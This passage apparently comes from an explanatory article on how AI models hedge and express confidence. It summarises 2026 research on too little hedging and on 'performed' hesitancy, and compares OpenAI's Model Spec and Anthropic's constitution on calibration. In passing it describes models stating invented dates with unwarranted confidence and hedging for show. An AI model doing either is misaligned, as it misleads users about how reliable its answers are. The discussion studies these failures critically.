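Researchers have criticised models for hedging both too little and too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises findings that models favour decisiveness and use little hedging language. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine expressions of doubt from "performed" hesitancy, and finds about twice as much of the performed kind in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts. Both criticisms can be true, because a model can repeat phrases like "it may be worth noting" throughout a page and still state an invented date without a hedge.

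### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, discourages needless hedging. Its 2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It says models should express confidence that matches their expected accuracy, in ordinary conversational language, and give a number only when the user requests one. The document lists several causes of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge and questions that nobody can settle, but has no standard wording for telling the user which applies.

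The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be calibrated, admit when it lacks knowledge, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should be open about its reasoning, which comes closer to asking for the basis of an answer.

Both documents call for something like a probability, mostly in words, and neither requires the model to indicate whether it remembered, derived or guessed an answer. A model could follow either one and write "I think it was 1874" both for a date it had seen in one old catalogue and for a date it had made up.
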